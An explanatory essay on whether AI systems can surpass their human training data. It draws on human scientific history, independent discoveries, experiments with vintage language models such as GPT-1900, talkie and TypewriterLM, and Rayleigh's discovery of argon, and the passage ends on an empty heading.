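# Human scientific progress as a precedent for AI exceeding its training data

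## The argument that humanity learned without a superhuman teacher

Human knowledge grows across generations because people learn what their parents and teachers know, a few of them discover something new, and the next generation learns that too. Researchers call this cultural accumulation, or cumulative cultural evolution. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) describes it as people using social learning to build on earlier discoveries, so that tools and technology grow more complex over the generations. Anatomy explains little of this growth, since people 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people now but were making stone tools. Their descendants worked out farming, calculus and nuclear physics without anyone who already understood these subjects to teach them.

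Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this history as a precedent. Every human physicist learned from what earlier people had written and said, and physics still advanced. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn mostly from text that people wrote. That seems to limit them to what people already know, but if people could go beyond their teachers without help from anyone wiser, perhaps these models can too.

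### Why imitation seems to set a ceiling

A language model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, with random values. During pretraining it processes a very large body of mostly human text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that superhuman AI would endanger humanity, illustrate this with a medical report in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book. The report mentions a patient's sudden confusion and tremors and breaks off just before the result of a blood test for ammonia. The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 percent, "normal" 20 percent, and other words the rest. The next word is "normal", so the training program changes every weight very slightly in the direction that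 would have made "normal" more likely, then goes on to the next word.

The error is measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Here the model gave "normal" a probability of 20 percent, so the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At 70 percent, it would have been about 0.36. Pretraining lowers the average error over the whole text. If p is the true frequency with which each word follows a given passage, and q is the probability the model gives that word, the average error is −Σ p ln q, which is smallest when q equals p.

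Pretraining is a kind of imitation learning, which means training a learner to reproduce what a demonstrator did. Here the demonstrators are the people whose writing is in the training data. People suspect a ceiling because a model with the lowest possible error continues a passage just as people would, mistakes included, and writing a truer sentence than the author wrote would not lower that error. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that imitating human text produces powerful abilities quickly but has "a natural ceiling (i.e., existing human knowledge)". *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2025) argues similarly that models that generate new data and retrain on it will recombine existing knowledge and stagnate if the whole cycle stays within the range of what people have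 already produced.

Reinforcement learning does not need human demonstrations. The model tries something, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and training shifts the model's weights towards whatever scored well. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, learned this way from games against itself and surpassed the best human players. When the score does not depend on human performance, progress is limited by what the scorer can judge. Human ability may therefore still be a limit if people do the rating, as they do when companies train chatbots to give answers that users like. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?* argues that such a system can become stronger than a human but can improve only as far as its raters can tell good answers from bad. Some scorers avoid this problem. A reader who replied to *Foom & Doom 1* pointed to proof-checking software,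 the economy and nature, all of which can reward a right answer that nobody knew in advance.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes much further than that reader. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the company he co-founded aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us".

### The argument in four steps

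Stated with its premises separate, the argument from human history runs as follows.

1. Each generation of people learned from teachers who knew less than that generation came to know.
2. A loop made this possible. People produce ideas, test them, criticise them and pass on what survives, and the next round starts from there.
3. AI systems can run this loop.
4. Therefore human data, from which AI systems start, need not be a ceiling on what they come to know.

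Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, but it rules out only a superhuman teacher, not new information. Astronomers could observe the sky, and physicians could see which patients recovered or died, but they had no one who already understood all this and could explain it. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes writes that people built language, science and the world economy "without angels dropping new training data from the heavens". In an earlier discussion, under *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he contrasted this with the recent history of AI. Language models had improved over the preceding six months, he wrote, because an outside intelligence, namely human engineers, had given them more layers, new data and new training methods. On that view, the rapid progress of AI so far comes from people running the loop on AI systems, not from the systems running it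 themselves.

Together, premises 1 and 2 refute the general rule that a learner can never exceed its sources, since one counterexample is enough. They do not establish whether a particular kind of learner has what the loop requires. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, for example, but they have no physics. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 3 and on how one defines the loop.

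### Mathematicians in a locked building

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to isolate learning that needs no outside data. Suppose a group of mathematicians is locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out with more and better knowledge of mathematics, and the gain is permanent. Nobody gave them new data and they ran no experiments on the outside world, so they improved only by thinking for longer.

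AI systems can do something similar with the help of a checker, an external procedure that decides whether an answer is right. In mathematics the usual checker is Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The AI searches for proofs, Lean accepts or rejects them, and training strengthens whatever led to the accepted ones. Byrnes argues that people built mathematics before any such program existed, relying on a trained sense of whether an idea is coherent. He calls this discernment and thinks it matters most in subjects like economics or law, which have no equivalent of Lean.

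When the mathematicians prove a theorem that nobody had proved before, they add to human knowledge, even though the theorem already followed from the axioms. One might object that they arrive with decades of schooling, and that a month's work only draws out what their schooling already implied. That is true of every theorem in a strict logical sense, but it doesn't show that people can't go beyond what they were taught.

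Byrnes draws three ingredients from this case and from biological evolution: generation, selection and open-ended accumulation. In evolution, organisms vary, the variants that work better survive, and new variation builds on the survivors. In science, people generate and share ideas, keep the ones that seem true or useful, and build further ideas on those. Premise 2 lists testing and criticism separately, but both are forms of selection here. The next sections cover these ingredients, starting with where new ideas come from.

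Byrnes used this division to answer Quintin Pope, another writer on AI, who had argued that human culture took off because people transmit ideas at a far higher rate than other animals, and that language models already share this ability. Byrnes accepts the comparison but says it covers only generation and transmission. A system with only those abilities can keep up with human knowledge and make small additions to it, provided that people do the selecting.

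Some simple mathematics supports him. Suppose a model writes a great deal of text and then trains on all of it. The frequencies in the training text, p, now equal the model's own probabilities, q, so the error is already as low as it can go. As a commenter on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) points out, ideal training then changes nothing. If the model had favoured its most likely words while writing, training would only make it more certain of what it would have said anyway. Any improvement must come from choosing among the outputs.

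In early 2025 Byrnes said that publicly available models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree, and that the gap lay between selection and accumulation. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and a healthy science deletes refuted ideas from its textbooks. A language model may notice an error during a conversation, but its weights don't change, so the correction is lost when the conversation ends. Byrnes still held this view in 2026. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* he imagines sealing a population of geniuses in a data centre for the equivalent of a hundred years, and expects them to produce whole new sciences. He does not expect this of a population of language models, even with much longer working memories.

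The best reply to Byrnes comes from another commenter on the interview. The commenter argues that humanity advanced over millennia because each generation learned what it could and then trained the next, not because individuals learned throughout their lives. AI developers can do the same, the commenter says, by having a million instances of one model work for a week and putting their results into the pretraining of its successor. Byrnes answers that the model would make mistakes, train them into itself, and reason from them to further mistakes, growing "dumber and dumber". A third participant doubts that this would happen if experiments and human reviewers checked the work first.

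Byrnes's worry is reasonable, but it applies to people too, who have passed down errors they were confident in for centuries. Passing on errors therefore doesn't distinguish AI systems from people. The disagreement is about whether AI systems, with whatever checks people attach to them, can remove errors faster than they add them, and a thought experiment can't settle that.

AI systems may also generate too little variety to make progress the way humanity did. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* argues that accumulation across generations requires high variance among learners. It reports evidence that language models' outputs cluster more tightly than human writing, even after adjustments to make them more random. A million copies of one model might therefore produce a range of ideas closer to one mathematician's than to that of a million mathematicians.

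Storing new knowledge looks easier than discovering it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a way to write new skills and information into a model's weights. One copy of the model sees a task together with an expert's demonstration, a second copy sees only the task, and training moves the second copy's predictions towards those of the first. Because the method needs a demonstration to learn from, it addresses how a model can retain knowledge but offers little insight into how it could discover any.

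### Predicting what the teacher could not

In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a single model can surpass its teachers just by learning from them well enough. Part of their case rests on Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which did some of the same things its programmers did when they played, such as considering how a game might continue, but much faster and more accurately. A model that learned general habits of reasoning from people might likewise apply them with fewer mistakes.

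The part of the argument about prediction uses the astronomer Tycho Brahe as an example. In the late 1500s Brahe carefully recorded the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler later found in those records that planets move in ellipses, and Newton's theory of gravitation drew on Kepler's work. A model trained only on texts written up to 1601 would have to predict every entry in Brahe's journal. It would do better the more accurately it could work out where Mars would be each evening, including when Mars would seem to stop and travel backwards. Training would strengthen any part of the model that could work this out, even though Brahe himself never found the laws behind the motions he recorded.

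As the example shows, "human data" includes many things that people wrote down but could not have predicted. The ceiling argument assumed that p, the pattern the model must match, reflects what people think. In Brahe's journal, p reflects where Mars was, plus some measurement error. Similarly, the doctor who wrote the medical report only had to copy down the ammonia reading, while the model has to guess it. The commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?* adds stock price records and the results sections of scientific papers, since people who could predict those results would not have needed to run the experiments.

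This argument removes the objection in principle, but an incentive to find a law does not guarantee that a model will find it. A model can lower its error on planetary positions by fitting curves to them, without learning anything a physicist would recognise as mechanics. Yudkowsky and Soares note that studies of language models trained on orbital trajectories, a close match to the imagined experiment, found that the models failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. They say it is a separate question whether present architectures, training methods and data are enough for AI systems to exceed their teachers, and that current models do not look quite there yet. In a later note, they mention signs of novel mathematical work by AI, but add that the models' skills do not seem general enough to beat the best humans at the most visionary research.

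The records also limit what can be learned from them. Brahe's journal contains enough data to recover the shape of an orbit, but it would not reveal what stars are made of, however well someone predicted its entries. People had to collect different data to learn that, so the loop is still needed. Getting from the journal to gravitation also took a succession of people, each building on the last one's work.

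### Whether it can happen and how fast

The four-step argument concludes that AI could exceed its training data, but it doesn't establish how quickly. Human scientific progress, the precedent it relies on, was slow by most standards, taking people with modern brains something like 100,000 years.

Anyone who expects AI systems to repeat the process quickly needs further premises, and Byrnes states his openly. He thinks it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two years of calendar time, to get from the first AI of a new, brain-like kind that does anything impressive to one that far outstrips people in essentially every field. His estimate rests on several claims that the example of the locked-up mathematicians cannot support. He holds that the brain runs on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet identified, that a machine version would need only about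 as much hardware as one gaming computer, and that machines could then run faster than brains, copy themselves and merge what the copies had learned. He does not defend the hardware estimate in that essay, and one reader complained that the more controversial claims rested on his intuition alone. Someone could reject all of these claims and still accept all four steps of the argument.

*Limits to Learning* gives a reason, drawn from human learning, to be cautious about how fast AI could progress. Learners progress quickly while they have someone to copy and more slowly once they have nothing left to imitate. A culture gets further than its individual members only because many of them try things at that slower pace and the next generation copies the few who did best. AI developers could get many learners by running copies of a model. But a million copies may not achieve as much as a million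 researchers, because the copies may all try the same things and some experiments can't be sped up.

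## Where new ideas come from, and models trained only on old text

Many scholars of invention think a learner with only old ideas to work with can still produce new ones by combining them. The suspicion that human data sets a ceiling on AI rests partly on the opposite intuition.

The economist Martin Weitzman expressed their view mathematically in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compared research to plant breeding, in which a breeder crosses two existing varieties, checks whether the hybrid is worth keeping, and uses the good hybrids as parents for further crosses. In this sense, Edison's electric light was a hybrid of the candle and electricity.

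A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the stock. If every pair produced one new idea, four ideas would yield six more in the first round. The resulting ten ideas form 45 pairs, 39 of them untried, so the second round would bring the stock to 49 and the third to 1,180. Most real pairs are useless. Suppose that a fraction p of them works and that researchers try every new pair. Each round then adds roughly pA times as many ideas as the previous one. If one pair in a thousand works, a stock of 500 ideas adds about half as many in each round as in the last, and progress slows to a stop, whereas a stock of 2,000 adds about twice as many each time, and progress accelerates.

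The number of possible pairs of ideas soon grows too large for anyone to try them all. Weitzman concluded that a society with many ideas would not run out of combinations, and that its growth would come to depend on how much work it could put into making them usable. A language model trained on medicine, geology and patents together has more pairs available to it than any one person has, but on Weitzman's account it would still be limited by the work of finding out which pairs are any good.

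A weakness of the recombination view is that nearly every discovery looks like a combination after the fact. One can accurately describe general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as gravity combined with the geometry of curved surfaces, but that description would not have helped anyone find the theory in 1905. Recombination makes it plausible that old ideas hold a lot of undiscovered knowledge, but it doesn't measure how far a particular discovery was from what people already knew.

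### Discoveries that several people made at once

Independent discovery is a rough measure of that distance. If two people who don't know of each other's work arrive at the same result within a few years, what they needed was probably available to anyone well informed. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray).

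In the 1960s, the sociologist Robert Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 discoveries that more than one person had made, which Merton called multiples. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton thought almost every discovery was potentially a multiple, because a researcher who sees a rival's paper usually abandons their own unfinished work and leaves no record of it. If he was right, a discovery depends more on the state of knowledge than on the discoverer, and an AI system that absorbed the same knowledge might be well placed to make the next discovery.

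These lists include only cases where several people succeeded, so they can't show what share of all discoveries were within easy reach. They also depend on how loosely one defines "the same discovery". And people working independently in the same decade not only read the same literature but also used similar instruments and saw similar things happen in their laboratories. A language model gets only the part that somebody wrote down.

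The historian of science Derek de Solla Price modelled multiples as a thousand blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of a thousand ripe apples on a tree. The probability that exactly k people reach for a given apple is about e⁻¹/k!, so two people will reach for about 184 of the apples and three people for about 61. Merton's counts are close to these, with 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 made by three. They match partly because Price chose the number of apples and people himself, so it is fairer to compare the ratios, which are 3.0 in the model and 3.5 in Merton's data. Chance can therefore produce roughly the pattern that Merton found, provided that the discoveries are ready to be made.

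In the same model, about 368 apples go unpicked. This is encouraging for adding AI researchers, since it implies that many reachable ideas are missed at any one time. More researchers would find more of these ideas, though many would find the same ones. Copies of one AI model may be especially prone to this because they tend to search in the same direction.

### Discoveries that needed a new framework

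Some discoveries seem to follow less directly from existing knowledge. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues this in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, he distinguishes deduction, which applies known rules; induction, which finds rules in many examples; and abduction, which invents an explanation for something puzzling. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly getting better at deduction, but have no mechanism for inventing a truly new explanation.

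General relativity is his main example, because Einstein had so little data to learn from. Newton's theory matched almost everything astronomers could measure. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to a hidden planet, Vulcan. According to The Decoder's summary of the argument, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have added the planet too, since it would have had no reason to rethink space and time. Einstein instead began by imagining an observer in free fall, who feels no gravity.

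Adding a planet was a reasonable response. Urbain Le Verrier, who proposed Vulcan, had used the same reasoning in 1846 to predict Neptune, which observers then found. This strengthens Zahavy's example, because a system that had learned from astronomy's successes would have learned to look for planets.

Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. The history fits this quite well. The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory in the summer of 1915, and that November he submitted closely related equations within days of Einstein. Two people could complete the work at about the same time once Einstein had supplied the assumptions.

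Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a case in which data could not settle the choice of framework. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, but in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz saved the ether by proposing that objects shrink in the direction in which they move. Einstein dropped it in 1905 and assumed that the speed of light is the same for every uniformly moving observer. Einstein's theory later proved much more fruitful, but at first the two explained the known data about equally well, so a system that scored theories only on prediction would have had no grounds to prefer his.

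A score can reward simplicity as well as accuracy. The minimum description length principle chooses the theory that minimizes L(theory) + L(data given theory), where L is length in bits. A theory with no ether and no special shrinking rule might well have the smallest total. Djajadikerta notes that existing programs of this kind have mostly rediscovered known equations. One of them, AI Feynman, recovered all 100 equations in a test set based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. However, people had already cleaned the data and chosen the variables.

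A discovery can depend mostly on choosing the right variables. The physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London in 1849 fell steadily with height above the Thames, which he took as evidence that bad air collected in low places. Low districts were also closer to contaminated river water. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak's victims but could not have arrived at a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded such a variable. That is true of the microbe, but John Snow showed in the 1850s that the disease followed the water supply. He used death records from Farr's own office and added the company that piped water to each house, which was easy to find out for someone who suspected the water.

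A new framework can also be a recombination of existing ideas. Darwin built natural selection partly from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics, and Wallace, who had also read Malthus, reached the same theory independently. A model trained on text has these authors' work in its data. The claim that such a model can never produce a new framework is too strong as a general rule, and relativity may be an unusually hard case.

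The models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, which is some experimental evidence for the pessimistic view. Djajadikerta notes that such a model can still predict orbits accurately. But when researchers tried to extract a law of gravity from one, it produced a different wrong law for each solar system, according to the Chinese science journalist 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. The model had learned something like Kepler's tables without Newton's explanation of them. However, it was a small special-purpose model that had not been trained on physics texts.

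### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis suggested training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI systems in a similar way, by whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

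The choice of cutoff year matters a lot because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity, the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same inside a small closed box, and a prediction that gravity bends light. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have much of what Zahavy calls the jump in its training data, if that data included German physics journals. The remaining work still took Einstein four years, but it was closer to the derivation that Zahavy thinks a machine could manage.

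An earlier training cutoff makes the task far harder. In 1875 physicists took absolute time and the ether for granted, scientists were still arguing over whether atoms were real, and nobody had discovered the electron. Medical books recommended mercury for syphilis, and many doctors blamed disease on bad air. It is very hard to believe that the best possible generative AI, trained on everything people knew in 1875, would invent quantum mechanics, the transistor and molecular biology. It might suggest better steam engines, or useful links between fields that had little contact.

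This thought experiment is persuasive about a model that only reads, but it doesn't compare AI with people. Scientists in 1875 could not have reached quantum mechanics from their libraries either. They needed the discoveries of radioactivity in 1896 and the atomic nucleus in 1911, which came from experiments. A fair comparison would either let the AI order experiments or ask what people could have worked out in 1875 without doing any.

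In genetics, the library of 1875 did contain more than its readers noticed. Gregor Mendel had published the basic rules of inheritance in 1866, and biologists ignored them until 1900. Darwin, meanwhile, had wrongly proposed that every cell sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. A model trained on all the text of 1875 would have had both theories in its data, with far more pages about Darwin's work than about Mendel's. If it matched the balance of opinion in its data, it would have backed the wrong theory, and to do better it would have had to judge Mendel's evidence on its merits.

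### GPT-1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, built a small version of the test that Hassabis described. His main model, GPT-1900, is a vintage model, one trained only on text written before a chosen date. It has 3.29 billion parameters (weights) and learned from about 22 billion tokens (word fragments). Hla then trained it further on physics texts, taught it to answer questions, and finished with reinforcement learning in which a modern language model judged its answers.

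Hla wanted to see whether the model could come up with quantum mechanics and relativity. His prompts gave it an experimental observation and the classical assumptions that the observation contradicted, and the model had to explain the conflict. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, his description of one version, lists problems including radioactive decay, the light that hot objects emit, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Making the light brighter releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, which makes no sense if light is a continuous wave. For general relativity, Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator.

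The model occasionally gave a striking answer. When asked about the photoelectric effect, it suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905. It did not develop the idea further, and most of its answers failed. Hla concluded that the model was most likely parroting, producing plausible-sounding phrases that were sometimes close to the truth.

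His caution seems right, since the good answers may have come from other sources. Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, so a model trained on old physics books could produce a sentence about separate pulses by repeating his theory. That would still be useful if the model could show why the theory deserved another look, but it did not do so.

The training method also gave the model help that no physicist had in 1900. A modern language model, trained on text explaining the photoelectric effect, scored its answers, and those scores favour answers that resemble modern physics. Over many rounds, this can steer a vintage model towards the right vocabulary even if its understanding does not improve. The argument from human history depends on people having had no wiser teacher, whereas this model had the judge. The prompts also helped by singling out the photoelectric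 effect from everything else that physicists found slightly odd in the 1890s, because recognising its importance was part of the achievement.

Contamination with later text is another problem. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes that his standard base model, trained on 22 billion tokens, includes some data from after 1900. He later built a stricter version without it. He also trained *GPT-1905*, a model of the same size, on about 40 billion tokens of text that cover Max Planck's early work on quanta but not Einstein's 1905 papers. Comparing the models on the same prompts could show how much a few more years of physics helps.

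### Talkie and TypewriterLM

The best-known vintage model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a modern twin on web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

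Comparing talkie with its twin shows how much of talkie's weakness comes from its training text. Talkie did about as well as the twin on tests of basic language understanding and arithmetic, but clearly worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Part of the remaining gap probably came from poor transcription, since software has to read old books from scanned pages. In controlled experiments using the same amount of computation, models trained on conventionally scanned text achieved only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

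Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie could learn to write programs in Python, a language that appeared about sixty years after its cutoff. The model received a few example programs and then had 100 attempts at each new problem, which counted as solved if any attempt worked. This is a generous measure, because a model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt would solve a problem about 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Vintage models still did far worse than modern ones, although their scores rose slowly with size.

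Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting one, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions, but a model could also make that change by chance, and a single example can't settle which happened. The test does show that a model can do something useful with a kind of text that did not exist when its data ended, as long as someone supplies examples and a program checks the results.

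*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, another vintage model, with a cutoff just before the First World War. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text. The paper compares it with other vintage models and two modern ones on ARC, a set of school science questions. Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

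| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

These scores matter for interpreting the relativity experiments. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so its failure to invent quantum mechanics is almost no evidence about the limits of AI. Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, which is unfair to the older models, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

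The corpus also contains less physics than one might expect from its 1913 cutoff. It consists almost entirely of books, most of the text dates from between 1800 and 1900, and scientific papers account for 0.13 percent. The corpus is in English, but Einstein published his main papers in German. A model trained on it may therefore lack texts that a physicist in 1913 would have read.

No vintage model seems to have overtaken talkie in size. In April 2026 its developers were training a larger one, comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, September 2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model similar in ability to the original ChatGPT.

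### How later facts get in

Talkie was supposed to contain no information about events after 1930. When its developers asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also produced details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Later facts can get into a collection of old text when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a modern editor adds an introduction or footnotes to an old one. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to detect documents containing anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Modern transcription software makes fewer mistakes than older software but sometimes inserts modern facts, so cleaner text can contain more leakage. Training a vintage model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. The talkie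 team used Claude to score talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the numbered lists common on the web.

Luo and colleagues took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, and built the model's vocabulary from the old text alone. When they taught it to answer questions, every word of each answer had to come from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". They acknowledge that they can't remove leakage completely.

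One way to check a cutoff is to measure how surprising later events are to the model. The researchers give it a short description of an event and add up −ln q over the tokens, where q is the probability the model gave each token. They divide the total by ln 2 times the description's length in bytes to get bits per byte. Talkie's surprise at events from a *New York Times* list rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The increase could have been smaller at first because the 1930s and 1940s were easier to predict, or because the leaked facts about Roosevelt and the war made those decades more familiar to the model.

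*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which introduces a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, gives a reason to distrust this check. It measures surprise on year-by-year histories of events before and after the cutoff. Surprise also rose for other models trained on old text, including one whose training data contained one of the test histories. A rise is therefore consistent with a clean cutoff but doesn't prove one, and it can't rule out the few leaked pages that would matter most in a test of discovery.

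### Fairer tests

A small vintage model's failure is informative only if a model of the same size would have succeeded after training on the relevant knowledge. Talkie's twin makes it possible to check this. The twin was trained on web pages that probably include many explanations of general relativity, so one could give both models the same prompts and see whether the twin can produce the theory. If the twin can't explain it either, the vintage model failed because of its size rather than its cutoff.

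Starting from a strong modern model would avoid the size problem, if one could make it forget. Yakura and colleagues point out that telling a modern model to act as if it lived in the past does not reliably remove what it knows. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* uses a method called unlearning, which adjusts a model's weights to suppress particular knowledge without retraining it from scratch. According to the Russian press report *ИИ не смог заново открыть почти половину базовых алгоритмов информатики* (2026), the researchers suppressed three public-weight models' knowledge of 20 basic algorithms, including Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The models could write programs, run them and correct their mistakes.

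Without hints, the three models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. General hints about the approach let them recover some more. With detailed step-by-step hints, the models sometimes did better than they had before the unlearning. A separate module that analysed failed attempts and suggested what to try next kept the models from stopping early, but it did not help them find any more algorithms.

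Unlearning may leave traces, so the researchers treat their figures as an approximate upper limit on what the models could reinvent. When they left the models' weights alone and only blocked words related to an algorithm's name, success fell by 19 to 39 percent, which is some evidence that names serve as a shortcut to stored solutions. Even so, if most of the result holds under stricter unlearning, recovering 11 of 20 algorithms with no hints would be much better than anything a vintage model has managed.

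Neither kind of experiment resembles the way people made discoveries. Einstein worked on gravity for about eight years and learned the geometry he needed from his friend Marcel Grossmann, while GPT-1900 answered one prompt at a time and could not look anything up or return to a problem later. One such model's failure is weak evidence of what many could do over years with libraries, criticism and experiments. A single convincing success would be stronger evidence, provided the researchers could show that the answer had not leaked into the training data.

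The history of multiples suggests what to test first. General relativity is a poor choice, because a model could fail at it and still be able to do most of what scientists do. Levine and colleagues suggest a paper and some patents that appeared after talkie's cutoff, which differ in how close other people were to the same idea. Several teams were building helicopters in the 1930s, when Igor Sikorsky filed his patent. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers was a multiple, as Alonzo Church and Emil Post reached closely related results the same year. But all three built on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which a model with a 1930 cutoff would have to find for itself. Chester Carlson invented xerography, the process behind the photocopier, largely on his own, and many companies turned it down. A model that could propose a workable helicopter but not xerography would be about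 as inventive as a well-informed engineer of 1930.

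## Experiment as a source of knowledge no teacher had

A model trained on text from before 1931 might propose a helicopter, but it can't build one and see whether it flies. Igor Sikorsky could build and test his VS-300, which first left the ground in 1939. At one stage it flew in every direction except forwards, and he had to find out why by changing the machine and trying again.

Experiments let people learn things that nobody knows yet. An experiment's outcome depends on how the world works, whatever the experimenter believes, so it can correct a mistake that every living expert shares. Humanity never had a superior teacher who could correct such mistakes.

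How much an experiment adds depends on how well people could predict its result. An outcome with probability q adds −log₂ q bits, by the measure of surprise that researchers apply to vintage models. A chemist who is 99 percent sure that a test will come out positive gains about 0.01 bits if it does and 6.6 bits if it doesn't. But a thermometer with a loose wire also gives unpredictable readings. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, therefore distinguish this measure from Bayesian surprise, which is how far an observation changes someone's beliefs. Much of the work in an experiment goes into checking that an odd reading isn't caused by faulty equipment.

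### How half a percent of extra weight led to argon

In the early 1890s the English physicist Lord Rayleigh was weighing nitrogen to measure its density more accurately. He obtained the gas in two ways, by removing the oxygen from air and by making nitrogen from compounds such as ammonia. Chemists believed that the two gases were identical, but equal volumes had different weights, and in 1892 he wrote to the journal *Nature* to ask its readers for suggestions. By 1894 he had found that his glass globe held 2.310 grams of nitrogen from air but only 2.299 grams of nitrogen from compounds. Repeated weighings of either kind agreed far more closely than that.

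Rayleigh tested the ordinary explanations first. Traces of hydrogen, a very light gas, might have made the nitrogen from compounds too light, so he deliberately added hydrogen and found that his purification removed it. Some of the gas might have been unstable fragments of molecules, so he stored a sample for eight months, weighed it again, and found that its density had not changed.

William Ramsay, a chemist at University College London, then passed nitrogen from air over hot magnesium, which absorbs nitrogen, until only a small amount of unreactive gas remained. Its spectrum had lines that matched no known element. In 1894 he and Rayleigh announced a new gas, which they named argon after the Greek word for idle. The weights fit this explanation. An argon atom weighs about 40 units and a nitrogen molecule 28, so if a fraction x of the supposed nitrogen is argon, the gas is heavier than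 pure nitrogen by a fraction 12x/28. Rayleigh's difference of 0.49 percent therefore implies that x is about 1.1 percent, close to the modern figure of 1.2 percent.

The periodic table had no place for argon, an element of weight 40 that reacted with nothing. Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the table, suspected that argon was only nitrogen with three atoms per molecule. Ramsay then isolated helium in 1895 and, with Morris Travers, neon, krypton and xenon in 1898, and chemists gave these gases a column of their own. Argon was also heavier than potassium, the element after it, which broke the rule that elements go in order of weight. Physicists explained this exception only after 1913, when Henry Moseley's X-ray measurements showed that the order follows the electric charge of the nucleus.

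In 1785, Henry Cavendish published a clue to the existence of argon. He had used electric sparks to remove the nitrogen from a sample of air, and a bubble remained, at most 1/120 of the nitrogen he began with. A person who had read everything in print by 1890, or a model trained on the same text, could have noticed this result but could not have told from the text alone whether the bubble came from a new element or a flaw in his method.

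### Why scientists argue with measurements

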